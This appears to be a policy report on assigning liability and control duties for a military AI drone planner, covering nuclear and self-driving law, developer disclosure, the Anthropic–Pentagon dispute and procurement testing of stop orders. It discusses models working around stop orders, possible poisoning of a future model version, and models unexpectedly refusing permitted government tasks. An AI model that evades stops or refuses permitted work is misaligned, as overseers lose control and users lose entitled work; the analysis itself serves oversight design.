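The economist Steven Shavell analysed rules of this kind in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (1987) and also explained why a party's ability to pay affects its behaviour. If the developer alone is liable but has assets of only 50, it can't lose more than 50. The fix would then save it 3 but cost it 4, so it won't make the fix. Compulsory insurance would protect the victims, but it would restore the developer's incentive only if the insurer could see whether the developer had made the fix and adjusted the premium accordingly. Norhashim notes that insurance works best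 when there is adequate information about the risks, which is often lacking for AI.

Private bargains can sometimes work as well as defined duties. A developer that bears the whole loss could pay the operator 2 to monitor, and the total would again be 7. But the developer would have to check that the operator was monitoring, which is difficult if the operator is an army on a secret mission.

The answer depends on the numbers. If monitoring lowered the chance by only 1 point, it wouldn't be worth its cost, and making the developer pay for everything would be as good as any other rule. The example also leaves some victims without compensation. Even when both duties are done, there is still a 1 per cent chance of an accident, and nobody would have to pay a farmer whose house was wrecked in one, because nobody had breached a duty.

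### Nuclear power: one party pays the victims

Nuclear liability law is designed to protect victims. The Paris and Vienna Conventions of the 1960s and the later agreements all follow the same principles, according to the *Nuclear Liability Factsheet* (2026) from WNTI, an industry body. The operator of a nuclear plant is solely liable for a nuclear accident there, even if it was not at fault. Lawyers call this channelling. The operator must also carry insurance or some other financial security.

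The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Exposé des Motifs of the Paris Convention* (2020), the convention's official explanation, gives the reasons for holding only the operator liable. Several firms might have contributed to an accident, and victims would have great difficulty proving which was legally liable. If victims could sue suppliers, every supplier would need insurance against the same risk, which would use up insurers' limited capacity without increasing victims' compensation. The drafters also considered operators best placed to keep their plants safe.

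Under the rules, a public authority designates the operator, normally the licence holder, and courts have to accept that choice. A victim can't sue the firm that supplied a faulty valve, and the operator can recover its payments from that firm only as far as a contract expressly allows. The operator can also recover them from an individual who caused the damage on purpose, but not from that individual's employer.

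In the invented example, making the operator alone liable gave a total of 9, because the developer had no reason to make the fix. A nuclear operator can improve on that through its contracts, either by paying a supplier 4 for a fix that saves it 6 or by adding a term that lets it recover losses from the supplier. Channelling liability to the operator therefore suits a buyer that knows what to ask for and has the bargaining power to get it. An electricity company that spends years buying a reactor and employs its own nuclear engineers probably meets both conditions. An army buying a planner built on a closed commercial model may not, since Norhashim's roundtable found that customers with few developers to choose from can face "take it or leave it" terms.

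If a country applied channelling to military agents, the farmer would know whom to claim against and would get paid without an inquiry into the model update. But the AI firm would lose nothing from a careless update unless the contract made it pay, and military contractors may have other legal defences. Even in the nuclear field, *Channelling of Nuclear Third Party Liability towards the Operator*, a law journal article, asks whether architects and engineers should be liable too.

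Armed forces face a more basic obstacle. Under the Paris Convention, the operator is not liable for damage directly due to armed conflict, hostilities, civil war or insurrection, and ordinary law decides who is liable. A military version with the same exception would not apply when an army used its drones in armed conflict.

The convention's rules on transport are a better model. When nuclear material moves between plants, the sender stays liable until another operator takes over, either under a written contract or by taking charge of the material. The sender has to prove that this happened, so somebody is liable throughout the journey. An operator can take on liability only if it has a direct economic interest in the material, which prevents firms from shifting the risk to an operator in a country with low liability limits. A ministry could use the same approach for delivery of the planner.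 The contractor would remain liable until the agency accepted a particular version in writing, and would have to prove that acceptance. It also couldn't pass its liability to a subsidiary with no assets.

### Self-driving cars: the company answers for the driving

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* divides responsibility by task. It moves responsibility for how a car drives itself from the person in the driver's seat to a company, while the other parties keep narrower roles.

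| Party | Main responsibility |
| --- | --- |
| Authorised self-driving entity, a company | Ensure that the car keeps driving itself safely and legally |
| Licensed operator, for journeys with nobody in charge | Detect problems during the journey and respond to them |
| User-in-charge, the person in the seat | Take over when the car asks |
| Secretary of State, the minister | Authorise cars, monitor them and penalise companies |

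Every authorised car must have one such company at all times, recorded in a public register. The minister's rules must aim to ensure that the company is of good repute, has good financial standing and can do the job competently. These criteria are close to the tests of ability to pay and ability to act. A licensed operator must meet the same standards. It also keeps the vehicle roadworthy and deals with breakdowns, according to the UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*.

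While the car drives itself, the user-in-charge commits no offence through the way it drives. The exceptions cover things a person can still control, such as where they leave the car parked, whether they pay tolls, and whether they deliberately tamper with the car so that it drives itself where it isn't authorised to. It is also an offence to use a car that was obviously in a dangerous state when the person switched self-driving on.

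The handover rule is the most useful part for the drone planner. A car can demand that the person take control, and the person becomes responsible for the driving again once the time allowed has passed. But the company can't use the demand to pass an emergency to the person. The person, including one with a disability, must be able to perceive the demand and have enough time to prepare and take over. The car must drive safely in the meantime and cope if nobody responds. If it fails to cope, the person keeps their immunity for what results, even though the time has run out. A military version of this rule would prevent a developer from claiming that the commander was in control because an alert had appeared on a screen two seconds before the accident.

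The Act also separates the duty to drive safely from the duty to compensate. CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a law firm's commentary, explains that the immunity covers only criminal liability. Insurers meet civil claims under a 2018 law, and the minister can order a company to put right loss or even "annoyance" that road users suffer, unless the infraction was wholly the licensed operator's fault. The victim gets paid without proving who wrote the faulty software, and the minister can still penalise the company that was supposed to prevent the fault. This fixes the main weakness of the rule based on breached duties.

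Companies know more about their cars than the minister does, and the Act has heavy penalties for hiding that information. The minister can require a company to nominate a consenting individual to be responsible for the information it provides. If the company gives false safety information, that individual also commits the offence, unless they took all reasonable precautions. The maximum sentence is 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a certain kind of accident and an accident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone.

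Independence is weaker. Special inspectors will investigate accidents to find the causes, not to assign blame, which should make witnesses more willing to talk. But the inspectors are civil servants appointed by the same minister who authorises the cars. If an investigation found that the government should not have authorised a car, the inspectors would be criticising their own employer.

Very little of this applies yet. As of 11 June 2026, the Act's provisions on authorised companies, licensed operators and users-in-charge had not come into force. Some smaller changes had, including one that extended the offence of tampering with a vehicle to cover its software. Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93* records that a separate permit scheme for automated passenger services began on 15 May 2026, without the section on civil penalties for breaking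 its rules.

The minister can't authorise any car until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) opened a consultation on a draft on 17 June, and the government's earlier call for evidence gave the second half of 2027 as the target for the detailed regulations. London's first robotaxi service runs under ordinary private hire licences, which require a human driver, and the new permit route was still unused in September, as Popa (2026) reported in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*. The Act's division of duties is carefully designed, but nobody knows yet whether it will lead companies to take more care.

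### Asking experts who is responsible

If the law offers designs but no evidence of their results, a ministry might ask experts instead. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest recent attempt, an MIT-led survey of 272 people in 37 countries. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings and reasons, see the others' answers, and can then revise their own. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people finished all of them. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each of the 24 risks.

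The experts rated seven types of actor from 1 ("not at all responsible") to 5 ("primarily responsible"). Developers of general-purpose AI had median ratings of 4 to 5 for nearly all the risks. Governments, regulators and standards bodies, which the survey treated as one type, had medians of 4 to 5 for most risks. Members of the public affected by AI had medians of 2 to 3 for most risks, although the experts considered them and the users of AI the most vulnerable.

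This is decent evidence that informed people expect AI firms and governments to do most of the work, but much weaker evidence about who should carry a particular duty. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's summary, defines responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they asked for a single rating of all three, without separating who could act from who should.

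The experts' written reasons suggest that they used the scale to rate both ability and obligation. One gave the affected public a low rating because they "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk", which concerns ability. Another rated governments highly because "it ultimately falls on them to protect the public", which concerns obligation. A government could therefore receive a 5 even if its regulator had no staff who understand the planner and no access to its logs.

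Saeri and colleagues regard disagreement about responsibility as largely a matter of values, which further data, including more experts' ratings, can't settle. They also didn't ask the panel which safeguards would work. Of the panellists who gave their type of employer, 102 worked at universities, 12 in government and nine at frontier AI companies, so relatively few worked in the organisations that would have to carry out the duties. The seven types of actor the panel rated didn't include procurement agencies, and national and international bodies shared a single rating.

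High ratings for AI firms don't mean they will act, either. Saeri and colleagues point out that a developer that slows down for safety bears the cost, while society gets most of the benefit. The developer in the invented example faced the same problem, since it would have spent 4 to get back 2.

A party needs to be able to perform the duty it is given. If a regulator ought to check the planner but can't, the government can hire engineers for it and give it access to the logs, but another party should carry the duty until then. A ministry can find out who is able to do a job by rehearsing it before anyone signs the matrix. For the duty to warn, the agency could send the AI firm a mock report of a flaw and measure how long the warning takes to reach the commander on watch. If that took two days, the warning would come too late to protect the people under the drones, despite a rating of 5.

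## What the developer must build and disclose, and whether it may restrict use

Like the duty to warn, several other duties fall to developers, because a buyer can't easily add them to a finished product. Developers have to build logs, limits on tools and a stop function, give notice of model updates, and disclose known failures. With the drone planner, the AI firm and the contractor each have a part in every one of these duties. A reasonable split would be:

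| Duty | AI firm | Contractor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log how the planner interpreted each order | Train the model to state its interpretation in a fixed format | Record it with the model version, the inputs and every command sent |
| Limit tools from outside the model | Report how the model behaves when a tool refuses a command | Make the flight software reject forbidden commands |
| Provide a working stop function | Train the model not to work around a stop | Cut off the tools on every drone and put it in a safe state |
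| Give notice of model updates | Announce changes and keep the old version available | Hold back the new version until the agency has tested it |
| Disclose known failures | Report failures from its own tests and from other customers | Report failures from the simulator and the field |

If the order is to wait unless a threat crosses Line Bravo, then before any drone moves, the log should show which objects the planner would treat as threats and where it places the line. It should also show the commands the planner sent, because a model's written explanation can differ from what produced its behaviour. In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) propose also recording which rules the output triggered, when people intervened and what happened afterwards.

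An army may reasonably refuse to let the developer read this log. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, can't see what Pentagon users type into them, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). But without access, the developer learns of a failure only if the army reports it.

The stop function has to work on eight copies of the planner, including those on drones that have lost radio contact. These drones can't receive a stop order, so the contractor should add a timer that sends each one home after a set time without contact.

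The duty to give notice of updates depends on how the model reaches the customer. If the planner calls a model on the AI firm's servers, the firm can change the model without the army doing anything. Under the Pentagon's arrangement with Anthropic, by contrast, Anthropic handed over a fixed model that it could not afterwards "access, alter, or shut down", as the district court found, and a new version had to replace the old one completely. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers tested each version before anyone used it. Under that arrangement, the update in the farmhouse accident couldn't have reached the drones until somebody on the army's side installed it.

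Even if the agency tests the system, the developer still needs to describe the failures it already knows about, because testing can miss rare ones. If one order in 1,000 triggers a failure, a test with 500 orders will miss it about 61 per cent of the time. The agency would need about 3,000 orders for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

### What the developers of 30 agents disclosed

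Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information, including guardrails and test results, about each of the 30 agents in their index. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries, or 56 per cent.

| Type of agent | Number | Safety entries with no public information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Business platforms | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| Browser agents | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
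| Chat assistants with tools | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |

Developers disclosed no results from their own safety tests for 25 of the agents, and there was no information about outside testing for 23. Nine agents had no documented guardrails. Nine had a documented sandbox, a closed environment that limits what an agent can affect. Five agents gave users little chance to intervene once a task had begun, which is a serious gap in a stop function even if there is a stop button.

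Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had a published safety document about the agent itself rather than the model inside it. All four come from companies that train their own models. The drone contractor is more like the business platforms, which build on other firms' models and had the largest gaps. Seven of the 13 platforms describe guardrails that customers can set up but no sandbox, which leaves the buyer to do much of the work of limiting the agent.

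As with stop functions, some of these safeguards may exist without public documentation, and only four developers sent Staufer and colleagues substantive comments on their index entries. The index also leaves out products that the public can't use. A ministry can demand unpublished documents. It should ask for tests of the whole planner, because a safety report on the model alone reveals little about how the planner will behave once it has maps, radios and flight software.

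### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

A developer that thinks its model is unsafe for some purpose can disclose the problem and let the buyer decide, or it can forbid that use. Anthropic did both, which led to the largest public dispute so far over what a military AI supplier may refuse.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. Anthropic's usage policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the district court, the Pentagon did not see these limits as a security risk at the time. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

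That autumn, while discussing the use of Claude on its AI portal, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, issued a memorandum ordering officials to put "any lawful use" into all the department's contracts to buy AI services.

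Anthropic gave a different reason for each refusal. It believed that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. It argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to give way. Otherwise, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business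 with the company.

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract, gave the reasons in a four-page memorandum, warning that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

### Two rulings under two laws

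Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had designated it under two laws, a defence procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713). Challenges to designations under the 2018 Act go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, where the cases are Nos. 26-1049 and 26-1162.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
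| --- | --- | --- |
| Law | § 3252, on sabotage or subversion by "an adversary" | § 4713, on sabotage or manipulation by "any person" |
| Ruling | 27 August, for Anthropic | 25 September, for the government, 2 to 1 |
| Was Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No, the law concerns covert acts, not open contract terms | Yes, the Pentagon had "ample support" for its view |
| Did the government punish speech? | Yes | No, it acted over a contract term |
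| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No, it had no notice before the penalties | Yes, it had prompt notice and a chance to contest them |

In California, Judge Rita Lin also considered Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, and blocked both. She found no evidence that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model. The government eventually dropped that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version, but it did not explain why the Pentagon's own tests would miss this. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining ground was its distrust of Anthropic.

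The ruling also found procedural faults. Hegseth had to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but the record contains no such discussion. The Pentagon's rules also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the Pentagon instead used one from Michael, who was negotiating with the party he was assessing.

In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military supply during a war, according to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The majority's September ruling relied on the restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude. These had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks that government users wanted, according to Stanciuc's *US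 appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). There had also been a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas military operation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, apparently because she thought Anthropic did not meet the 2018 Act's definition of a supply chain risk. According to Clearinghouse's summary, she argued that Anthropic did meet it, but that was the majority's position, so a "not" is probably missing from the summary.

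The courts disagree partly because the statutes differ. A stubborn supplier is easier to describe as "any person" who might manipulate a system than as "an adversary". But both courts apply the same constitutional rights to free speech and a fair hearing, and their rulings on those rights are hard to reconcile.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the majority's reading gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive. It also objects to the lack of notice and to the majority's finding on free speech. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, argues that the ruling widens what counts as a supply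 chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

The full court had not announced a decision by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work on them.

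Neither ruling settles whether a developer may restrict military use. The district court accepted that the Pentagon can choose another vendor, and Anthropic had offered to help it move to one. The litigation is about what else the government may do to a supplier that refuses.

### The government's case

The argument for "any lawful use" has four premises:

1. An elected government answers for the use of force, and a company doesn't.
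2. Whoever answers for a decision should have the authority to make it.
3. A supplier that forbids lawful uses takes some of that authority.
4. Limits that commanders can't see may cause operations to fail.

Anthropic accepts most of the first premise. Amodei said in his public refusal that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". Stanciuc quotes the D.C. Circuit majority as likewise leaving the balancing of AI's risks to "the President and the Secretary of War". The second premise also seems right, since it is unfair to hold people accountable for choices that others made.

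The third premise is true only when the government has no good alternative. A company that won't sell its model for autonomous weapons doesn't stop a government from building them with another model. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. But the Pentagon gave itself six months to phase out Claude. If it needs that long to replace a model, it can't quickly change suppliers when a disagreement arises in the middle of a war.

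The premise is also true if the supplier wants a say during operations. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the red lines. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any operational role beyond its usage policy. But if exceptions did work that way, the government was right to object. A commander can't wait for a supplier to answer the phone, and the supplier wouldn't know enough about the mission to decide well.

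Hidden limits are a real danger, but the courts considered different versions of that danger. The usage policy was only a contract term, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it. Claude Gov also had a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but it could not block anything and Anthropic could not see the scores. But a model can be trained to refuse some requests, and it will keep refusing them on a disconnected network that its developer can't reach. Judge Lin's finding that Anthropic had no access to deployed models therefore doesn't fully resolve the D.C. Circuit's concern.

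The California record contains little evidence that this had harmed the government. The incident the government cited most involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model instead of Claude Gov. The model refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

An "any lawful use" clause wouldn't remove refusals of this kind. It changes what the supplier can object to but not the model's training, and a supplier that signs it may not know everything its model will refuse. The fourth premise is a good argument for making every supplier disclose the refusals it knows about, and for testing the planner on orders close to them. It also suggests requiring the planner to do something safe when the model refuses, such as holding position and telling the commander. It gives much less support to banning restrictions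 that the supplier has openly written into a contract.

### The developer's case

Anthropic's argument can also be put as four premises:

1. The developer knows where its model is unreliable.
2. Claude is not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare.
3. The law lags behind what AI can do, so a use can be lawful and still do serious harm.
4. A company may decline to supply its product for uses that it considers unsafe or wrong.

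The developer has only part of the knowledge needed to judge the first premise. Anthropic trained Claude and has studied its failures, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". But Anthropic can't see how the Pentagon uses Claude and doesn't supervise the Pentagon's tests. The Pentagon knows more about the missions, the other safeguards and what happens when a human crew makes the same decision. Reliability depends on all of this, so neither side can judge it well alone.

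The second premise is a factual claim that will hold only for a limited time, because models improve quickly. It would be more convincing if the developer tied the restriction to a test, so that Claude may not select targets without human approval until its error rate on agreed scenarios falls below an agreed level. A third party should run the test, since the developer might want to avoid blame and the Pentagon might want the capability. Such a restriction would resemble an ordinary safety limit, like an aircraft's maximum load.

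The third premise concerns surveillance, and better models make it more pressing. An agency may lawfully hold scattered records about a person that nobody has time to put together. A capable AI agent could combine them for millions of people without the agency obtaining any new records. The law might not forbid this because its drafters didn't think it was possible.

But legislators, rather than a company, should decide how much surveillance is acceptable, because they can hold hearings and face the voters in a way that Anthropic can't. The fourth premise avoids this objection by making the smaller claim that the company decides only what it will supply. This is persuasive while competitors are willing to take the work, but it would be less so if all the leading developers imposed the same limit. Nearly all the agents in Staufer and colleagues' index run on models from three companies, so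 a shared refusal could restrict use much as a law would, without voters having any say.

Under these arguments, a developer could restrict use if the contract states the restriction before delivery, in terms specific enough to test. A buyer who objects can then choose another product. The developer shouldn't be able to tighten the restriction during a mission or hide it in the model's training. For the drone planner, "not for selecting targets without human approval" would meet these conditions. A general right to object to uses that the AI firm considered irresponsible would be too vague, because a commander couldn't tell in advance what it ruled out.

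### Keeping the model replaceable

Wei and Shu propose a design that would make such disputes less damaging. Their aim is "decision sovereignty", which means that the state keeps control of six things:

- which outputs can inform which actions
- how the system divides tasks among models
- which model version is in use
- the limits on use, including when the system refuses
- the logs
- final approval of actions.

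Commercial models would supply analysis and suggestions in a common format. State-owned software would check each suggestion against the state's rules and send difficult cases to more senior people. An authorised person would have to approve any action with serious consequences before it was taken. The common format would let the army replace one supplier's model with another's without rebuilding the rest of the system.

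The proposal responds to five ways a supplier can influence military decisions without formal authority. For the drone planner, four of the five have fairly clear remedies.

| Supplier's influence | With the drone planner | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limits on use | The model refuses to track a vehicle | A second model, and limits set in the army's own software |
| Changes of version | An update alters what "near the crossing" means | Fix the version and keep the right to go back to an old one |
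| Withdrawal | The AI firm ends the contract | A tested replacement, or a simpler mode without the model |
| Control of information | Only the AI firm can see why the model refused | Logs that the army owns |

Habit is harder to deal with, because staff who use one model for years may stop giving orders it handles badly, without noticing that the supplier's choices have changed how they work.

The Pentagon already had parts of this design. Claude Gov was a fixed version that Anthropic could not alter or switch off, and the Pentagon decided when to install a new version. Anthropic's remaining influence came from the model's training, the contract and the supply of later ones. The six-month phase-out suggests that the missing part was a replacement the Pentagon could use immediately.

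Wei and Shu offer a conceptual argument but no experiments. They also withhold the internal methods of their design, the Energetic Paradigm, as trade secrets, so nobody can check from the paper whether it would work. Applying the design to the planner raises at least three difficulties.

Two models that use a common format can still interpret the same order differently. Both might return a list of waypoints, for example, but interpret "hold" in different ways. The agency would have to repeat the test of orders for every replacement, and again whenever either model changed, so a spare model is useful only if somebody pays to keep it tested.

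State-owned software can also block a command that the model sends, but it can't force the model to send one. If the model refuses, the command has to come from another model or a human. Changing supplier achieves little if the main models share a weakness or their makers impose the same terms.

The design also works better for software that advises a commander than for an agent that acts. Wei and Shu want models to produce suggestions, "not executable commands", with people reviewing them at set points. The planner sends flight commands continually, and when a drone loses contact, nobody can review the commands from the copy on board. The army could approve a range of actions before the mission and enforce it with software on each drone. The state would then control the limits, but the planner would still choose among the permitted actions on its own.

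Whoever writes the state-owned software takes on a developer's duties. If the ministry writes it, the ministry has to log the software's decisions, make its stop function work and disclose its failures. If a contractor writes it, the army may now depend on the contractor instead of an AI firm.

Replaceable models are still worth paying for, because the AI firm could keep its restriction without endangering a mission, and the army could reject the restriction without losing its planner. But if the ministry controls every limit, it can loosen one without any supplier knowing. A supplier's objection is a poor safeguard against misuse, but an army that removes that safeguard should let someone independent see the rules and the logs.

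## Writing control duties into procurement

An army can read the planner's logs, retest it after an update or replace its model only if the procurement agency secured those rights in advance. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a report for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, argues that procurement is where a state can turn its promises about military AI into specifications that bind a supplier. *The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli and Afina, 2025) calls such purchasing rules a form of "soft law", because a firm that wants the contract has to meet them even if no statute requires it.

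### Six phases of a purchase

Goussac and Boulanin divide a typical military purchase into six phases. They discuss control mainly in the second and fifth phases, but their reasoning also applies to the other four.

| Phase | What the agency must decide about control | With the drone planner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assess the need | Whether the job needs an agent, and what the agent may do alone | Could simpler drones and two more operators watch the crossing? |
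| Specify requirements | What counts as obeying, and how to prove it | Set a time limit and a failure rate for stop orders |
| Explore suppliers and invite tenders | What evidence bidders must supply | Ask for test results on the whole planner |
| Evaluate, negotiate and select | Who checks the claims, and which results rule out a bid | Give the stop test to people with no stake in the sale |
| Manage contract and delivery | What the supplier owes after delivery | Accept one named version, with notice of any other |
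| Review | What evidence would lead the army to restrict or retire the agent | Compare stops in the field with stops in the test |

The first phase is easy to rush because somebody usually wants the product by then. Goussac and Boulanin want agencies to ask whether something without AI would be enough, and whether the army could use the agent within its legal obligations, policies and resources. For the planner, those resources include people, so the agency should check before the purchase whether one officer can attend the checkpoints for eight drones.

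Suppliers can help with this phase, since they know what their software can do. But Goussac and Boulanin warn that close collaboration may let industry shape the military's requirements. As a simple precaution, the agency could write down what it needs before it meets any vendors, then record each later change and who suggested it.

In the third phase, the agency can ask bidders for a model card and a system card, which Britain's Defence AI Centre recommends in its handbook for practitioners. Whittaker explains in *AI and Defence* that a model card describes a model's purpose, performance and limitations, while a system card covers the risks of the whole system in its setting. If a bidder supplies only the model card, the agency gets a description of the AI firm's model but not of the bidder's own system.

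In AI procurement, the phases often overlap or repeat. An agency that buys the planner in instalments may be reviewing one version while specifying the next, so it has to make these decisions more than once.

### Making "the agent shall obey stop orders" testable

If the draft specification includes the sentence "the agent shall obey stop orders", the army and the contractor could both sign it and later disagree about whether the planner complies. For example, a drone might finish its current sweep before stopping, or treat "leave that for now" as a suggestion.

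In Britain, the Ministry of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), better known as JSP 936, rules out requirements this loose. Projects must define performance targets for the setting in which the AI will work, and show that the AI meets them, with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. A testable version of the stop requirement could specify the following points, though the figures are only examples.

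| Open question | Testable answer |
| --- | --- |
| Whose orders count? | Those of the officer on watch and anyone the commander has named |
| In what words? | Any phrase on a list that military operators wrote, spoken or typed |
| What is stopping? | Every drone in radio contact drops its task and holds position |
| How fast, and for how long? | Within five seconds, until an authorised person releases it |
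| In what conditions? | A random draw from an agreed mix of missions, including jamming and false reports |
| How reliably? | Fewer than 1 failure in 100 orders, with 95 per cent confidence |
| Which planner? | The version named in the contract, on the hardware the army will fly |

Drones that have lost contact need a separate requirement for the timer that sends them home.

The specification also has to define failure. A trial should count as a failure if any drone keeps going after a stop order, because a commander who orders a stop wants every drone to stop. If each of eight drones independently missed 1 stop order in 100, at least one would keep going after about 8 per cent of orders.

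The figure of 1 in 100 also needs a justification. One justification JSP 936 allows is that the AI is no riskier than the people or technology it replaces. If human drone crews miss 1 stop order in 200, a planner that misses 1 in 100 would be worse than the crews it replaces.

### What 299 trials without a failure show

Imagine a planner that is just bad enough to fail the requirement because it disobeys exactly 1 stop order in 100. It has a 0.99 chance of passing any one trial and a 0.99ⁿ chance of passing n trials in a row. The agency wants to keep the chance of being fooled by such a planner to 5 per cent or less:

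0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The planner therefore has to pass 299 trials without a failure. To show that it disobeys less than once in 1,000 trials, it has to pass 2,995, by the same calculation with 0.999. The number of trials needed is approximately 3 divided by the failure rate.

The 95 per cent means that a planner with a failure rate of 1 in 100 or worse would pass the test at most 5 per cent of the time. The chance that a planner which passes is good enough need not be 95 per cent, since it also depends on how good planners tend to be.

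The agency should fix the number of trials and the pass mark in advance. If it wants to allow one failure, it needs 473 trials instead of 299. It also has to limit retakes, because a planner that fails 1 time in 100 has about a 5 per cent chance of passing the 299-trial test once, but a 14 per cent chance of passing at least once in three attempts. But a planner ten times better than required, with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, would still fail the test about a quarter of the time. A fair contract would let the supplier try again after finding and fixing the cause, with a full set of new trials and a record of every attempt.

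This assumes that the trials are independent. If the agency runs 30 scenarios ten times each, it has 300 results, but software that handles a scenario correctly once will often do so every time. In the worst case, the agency has only 30 separate pieces of evidence, which would show a failure rate below about 1 in 10. Each trial therefore needs a new combination of order, mission and conditions.

The test conditions must also resemble those the planner will face in use. Suppose that one mission in ten involves jamming and the test includes none. A planner that always stops on a clear channel and never stops under jamming would pass all 299 trials and then fail to stop on 1 order in 10. Even a realistic mix of conditions doesn't represent an enemy who searches for those in which stopping fails, so the agency also needs a red team. It shouldn't count the red team's attacks as random trials.

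Most of the trials will probably take place in a simulator. JSP 936 requires projects that test in one environment and operate in another to analyse the differences and deal with them. For the planner, running some of the stop trials with real drones would show whether the simulator reproduces radio delays accurately.

Updating a model after acceptance undermines the trial result because the trials sampled the old version's behaviour. The new version may stop more or less reliably, and the old version's 299 successes can't show which. An engineer can often show that replacing one bolt leaves the rest of a machine unaffected, but this is much harder with a language model because training for one purpose can alter other behaviour. JSP 936 requires tests of both old and new behaviour after an update, partly because a model can lose abilities it had before (catastrophic forgetting). It also requires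 fresh evidence after substantial changes to the processor or operating system.

A shorter retest gives a weaker result. With 59 trials and no failures, the agency could claim only a failure rate below 1 in 20. Repeating all 299 trials, at ten minutes each, would take only about 50 hours on one simulator.

The planner can also get worse without any update, because the enemy changes tactics or the army sends it somewhere new. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) warns that a system that tested well can fail six months into use. The agency should therefore repeat the test on a schedule as well as after updates, using new scenarios from recent missions.

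### Contract terms that last beyond delivery

The acceptance test covers the planner only on the day of delivery, so the contract has to keep the control duties in force for as long as the army uses the planner.

| Term | What to write into the contract | What it prevents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent testing | The agency, or testers it chooses, may test any version and simulate attacks on it | Relying on the supplier's own results |
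| Access to logs | The army owns the logs and can read them without the supplier's software | An inquiry that can't establish who did what |
| Update notice and retesting | The supplier gives notice of every change, and the old version stays in use until the new one passes | Another farmhouse accident |
| Incident reporting | The supplier reports relevant failures at any customer within a fixed number of hours | Learning of a known flaw from an accident |
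| Replacing the model | The army gets the interfaces, test data and help it needs to run another model | Dependence on one AI firm |

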